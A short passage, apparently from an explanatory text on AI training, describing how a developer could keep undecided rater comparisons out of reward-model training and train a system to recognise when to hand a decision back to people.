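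The developer also has to keep unsettled cases separate in the training data. If raters could give a third answer, "I haven't decided", she could leave those comparisons out of the reward model's training and instead train the system to recognise when it should hand a decision back.
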